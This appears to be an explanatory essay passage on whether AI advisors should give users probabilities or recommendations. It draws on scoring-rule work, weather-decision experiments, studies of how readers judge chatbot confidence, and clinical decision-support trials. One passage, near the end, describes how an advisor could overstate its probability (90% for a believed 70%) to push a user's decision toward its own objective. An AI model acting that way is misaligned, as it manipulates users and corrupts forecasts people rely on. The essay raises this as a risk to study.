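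The user wants the shortest list of outcomes that leaves out nothing important. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably elicit such a list from a single predictor. Sometimes the crudest summary is all the user needs, and in those cases it must receive the top score. A predictor can then give the same summary when it omits something decisive, and the user cannot tell.

Two predictors can solve the problem. One proposes a list of outcomes, and the other may split any of them into finer ones. The first scores higher for a simpler list, but loses a larger amount if a split changes the user's decision. In the software example, the second predictor would separate minor from major failures, the manager would go back to the old system, and the first predictor would lose more than it gained by keeping its list short.

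Hudson and colleagues tried the idea on code. Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better without seeing either. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. A prompt that insisted on brevity cut this to just under 2 but made the tests less useful. When told to act as if it were playing the two-predictor game, Opus 5 produced shorter lists that led to more accurate choices than the ordinary prompts did.

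These results assume that the predictors know how the user turns forecasts into decisions. An advisor can leave the final calculation to the athlete, but it has to know something about the athlete's priorities to choose which outcomes to mention.

Finally, some questions never resolve. An athlete may wonder whether, after full reflection, they would put their career ahead of a lower risk of lasting pain. No one will ever observe the answer, so the Brier score can't be calculated. A developer could substitute a question that does resolve, such as what the athlete will say after a week's thought and a talk with two former patients. The Brier formula can score an advisor's forecast on that question, but the answer may depend on which two patients the athlete meets.

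Scientist AI is designed to give probabilities even for claims that nobody can observe, by judging how well they explain the records. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, and say that nothing guarantees the predictor will reach moral truth. LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. The predictor can estimate whether an action would break a moral principle, but the user decides whether to follow that principle.

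## Do people decide better with probabilities than with a recommendation?

An advisor that states only probabilities leaves the user to decide what to do. The athlete has to weigh six probabilities against the value of their career, and may choose badly even if all six are accurate.

### Salting roads against ice

Psychologists at the University of Washington have studied this question with a computer game about winter roads. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reported that people decide better when weather forecasts include probabilities. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation supervised by Joslyn, describes several experiments with the game.

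In the first, 304 students each managed a town's roads for 120 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $6,000 if it froze, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. Students who finished with enough virtual money received a few real dollars.

Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this. A fourth also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the one-in-six threshold. This was the best possible advice because the game gave every player the same costs.

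LeClerc graded each decision by its expected cost, so luck didn't affect the grades. These are the results for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first:

| What students saw besides the temperature | Average loss per night compared with the best policy | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) | Salted when the chance was just below the threshold | Failed to salt when it was just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
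| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Students given frequencies did significantly better than those given advice. The difference between students given percentages and those given advice could be due to chance, and students given advice did not do significantly better than those given only the temperature.

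Following the computer's advice every night would have matched the best policy, but students gave up on it after three nights on average. LeClerc suspects that false alarms were the reason. On the 60 nights with the more accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salting 42 times, and it didn't freeze on 25 of them. Good advice to salt at a 20% chance of freezing looks like a waste of money four times out of five, but a 20% forecast doesn't look wrong when the night turns out mild.

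For the other half of the game, LeClerc raised the average error in the temperature forecasts from about 3.3°F to 6.5°F. Average losses rose from $91 to $355 a night for students with percentages, and from $127 to $459 for those with advice. But when students saw the inaccurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to their decisions or their trust. Those students later rated their trust in the accurate forecasts at 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who had seen the accurate forecasts first.

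Probabilities helped the students, but every group would still have done better on average by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. With the accurate forecasts, always salting would have cost $76 a night more than the best policy, and every group lost more than that. With the inaccurate forecasts, always salting was the best policy, because the chance of freezing was never below 26%.

The students' most common mistake was taking too many risks. Those who said they used a percentage threshold for salting put it at about 31% on average. Waiting for 31% is expensive, because leaving a road unsalted at a 25% chance of freezing costs $1,500 on average. Of 155 students who saw percentages or frequencies, only 2 said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty.

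### How sure a chatbot sounds

Chatbots often answer without stating a probability, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well readers do this. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers from three now-superseded language models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which readers could not see.

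Readers usually overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, the models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer at least 74% of the time, but readers' estimates were higher for it only about 60% of the time. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

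In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. They then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. This simulated a chatbot that honestly says how sure it is. The table shows the calibration errors:

| Model | Model's own probability | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
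|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Readers also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between the three wordings that gave the best results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average result across all the cutoffs they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations.

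In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their estimates but did not make their answers more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. Steyvers and colleagues explain that participants could tell when an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

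A patient who hears "have the operation, but I'm only somewhat sure" can't tell how much better the operation is likely to be than the other treatment. Odds for both treatments would let the patient compare them.

### Forecasts and recommendations for doctors

Doctors know their subject better than these participants did, but better forecasts don't always change doctors' decisions. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 US oncologists read descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer. They estimated how long each patient would live and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care or discuss plans for future care. They answered again after seeing a survival forecast from a hypothetical algorithm.

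The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%. Forecasts in months improved accuracy, but telling oncologists only how a patient compared with their other patients did not. The two care decisions changed by only 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points.

The researchers centred each forecast in months on the same figure they used to grade the oncologists' answers, so the gain in accuracy partly measures whether the oncologists copied the forecast. The lack of change in care doesn't show that they ignored it. If a doctor would offer palliative care to someone with either 12 or 21 months to live, learning which is right shouldn't change the decision.

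Prompting clinicians to act can have a larger effect. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a US study by Manz and colleagues with 20,506 participants, in which a machine-learning system triggered prompts to clinicians. Documented conversations about serious illness rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Manz's study took place in real care and Parikh's used written cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a prompt. The increase also doesn't show how many of the extra conversations suited the patient.

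In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of recommendation with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for four to six complicated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case in advance, so the ratings didn't depend on what later happened to a patient.

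The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without AI advice.

| AI advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
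| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did not do significantly better or worse with any kind of advice than with none. But those who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendations were often poor. Many chose something close to the recommended treatment, such as the same fluids with a different level of blood-pressure drugs. Some said the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

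Neither Parikh and colleagues nor Sivaraman and colleagues compared doctors given probabilities with doctors given a recommendation, so their studies can't settle which is better. The evidence from courts is even weaker. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on AI aids for judges and conclude that the aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

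The Wisconsin bail experiment shows how a recommendation can hide a value judgement. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of its data, suggests that the algorithm's recommendations may be too severe unless a community considers missed court dates and new crimes harmful enough. A judge who sees only a recommendation of cash bail can't tell how harmful those outcomes are assumed to be.

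### When a recommendation may be better

The physicians in the sepsis study took a median of 106 seconds per case. Nobody can compare 16 treatments in that time by multiplying probabilities and utilities. Some physicians who saw several options were frustrated when the options conflicted. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely more on algorithms when they must decide quickly.

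Some people also find probabilities harder to use than others do. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) studied these differences with the road-salting game and linked better numeracy to better decisions.

The arithmetic also grows with the number of treatments and outcomes. The back patient has two treatments with three outcomes each, which requires six probabilities and one utility. Five treatments with eight outcomes each would require 40 probabilities and six utilities. An advisor could shorten the list, but would then have to decide which outcomes matter to the patient.

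Whether patients do better with probabilities than with a general recommendation depends on how often they misuse the probabilities and how badly the recommendation fits them. If half the patients are athletes and half are office workers, recommending the operation to everyone gives an average utility of 70, compared with about 76 if patients see the probabilities and all choose correctly. A wrong choice lowers an athlete's utility by 26 points and an office worker's by about 12, so probabilities do better as long as fewer than about 32% of each group choose wrongly.

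In the road-salting game, students given percentages sometimes chose wrongly when the chance of freezing was just above the threshold at which salting becomes cheaper on average. Those mistakes cost little. At a 20% chance of freezing, leaving the road unsalted costs an average of only $200 more than salting it. An advisor could also ask patients how much they value each possible outcome and then do the arithmetic for them, which would work if they answered accurately and followed the advice.

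### Advice only when it is likely to help

Even when advice is correct, an expert may have to spend time deciding whether to believe it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed AI advisors that account for this time and give no advice when it is unlikely to be worth it. In their setting, an expert makes a yes-or-no decision, sees the AI's advice and then keeps or changes the decision, so advice can improve the decision only when it contradicts the expert.

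A simplified version of their calculation is

expected gain from advice = chance the expert accepts it × (chance the advice is right − chance the expert is right) × value of a correct decision − cost of considering the advice

Suppose a radiologist sees no fracture, but an AI advisor estimates a 70% chance that there is one. By that estimate, accepting the advice would raise the radiologist's chance of being correct from 30% to 70%, a gain of 0.4. Suppose also that a correct decision earns 100 points and that we deduct 10 points for the time spent considering the advice. If the radiologist has a 50% chance of accepting the advice, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 10 points, so the advisor should show it. If the chance is only 20%, the expected gain is −2 points, so the advisor should withhold it.

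The method needs data on each expert's past decisions, confidence and responses to advice. Someone must also decide how much of the expert's time a better decision is worth. Wolczynski and colleagues tested it on real datasets with simulated experts modelled on research about people. Their advisors added significantly more value than the alternatives, and when they added none, they avoided making the expert's decisions worse. The most common kind of advisor caused the largest losses.

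The sepsis study gives a reason to doubt the assumption that physicians only accept or reject advice. On those cases, always following the recommendation would have produced fewer top-rated choices than the physicians made alone, so an advisor built on that assumption would probably have withheld it. Yet physicians who saw the recommendation did at least as well as without it, apparently because they could adapt it. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test an advisor that selectively shows recommendations, so this is only indirect evidence.

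An advisor that predicts how people will respond may have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that people often move only part of the way towards advice, and describes how an advisor can use a recommendation to shift the final decision towards its own objective. Suppose a patient believes that an operation has a 50% chance of success, and averages that with the probability the advisor states. An advisor that believes 70% must say 90% to bring the patient to 70%. This exaggeration raises the advisor's expected penalty under the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, but an advisor rewarded only for the patient's final decision would not incur that penalty.

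Wolczynski and colleagues want advice to be convincing as well as accurate, but in their design the stated confidence is the model's estimate of the probability that the advice is right. If training could change that number to win more agreement, the number would no longer be a reliable forecast.

### A recommendation with its probabilities and utilities

An advisor can also give a recommendation together with everything it depends on. It could tell the office worker to exercise and list the odds for both treatments. It could add that the advice assumes a partial recovery is worth 85 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the operation becomes the better choice if that value is below about 71. A program can calculate the recommendation from these numbers, so a developer can reward the advisor for its probabilities alone. But if patients follow the recommendation, the forecast for the other treatment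 still goes untested.

LeClerc tested parts of this format separately. In the second road-salting experiment, with 169 students, one group saw the computer's advice with an explanation of the costs and threshold behind it, but not each night's chance of freezing. Their error rate near the threshold was 34%, compared with 41% for students who saw only the temperature and 35% for students who saw the advice without an explanation. Neither trust nor average expected cost differed significantly between the groups.

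The third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with the chance of freezing:

| What students saw besides the temperature | Average expected cost per night | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,121 | 2.43 |
| Advice and percentage | $1,034 | 2.47 |
| Advice and frequency | $1,054 | 2.77 |

Both combinations led to significantly better decisions than the temperature alone, though only the one with frequencies significantly raised trust. LeClerc considers the combination the best format he tested. But no group in this experiment saw only probabilities or only advice, so we can't tell from it whether the combination is better than either one alone. Salting every night would still have cost less, at $1,000.

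Evidence from medicine suggests that professionals would use both forecasts and recommendations. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* reports that clinicians who doubt an AI recommendation will use a model that predicts outcomes, if they have one, to look for a better treatment themselves. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, specialists who run heart-lung machines wanted recommendations to be optional. They preferred a decision tree to a chart of probabilities as an explanation, although this doesn't show that they would decide better with it.

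None of these studies tested a recommendation that stated both its probabilities and its assumed utilities. The main benefit of stating the utilities is that people can see when they differ from their own. For example, an office worker might read that the advice values a partial recovery at 40 and realize that this doesn't fit their situation. The road-salting game couldn't show this benefit because every player had the same costs.
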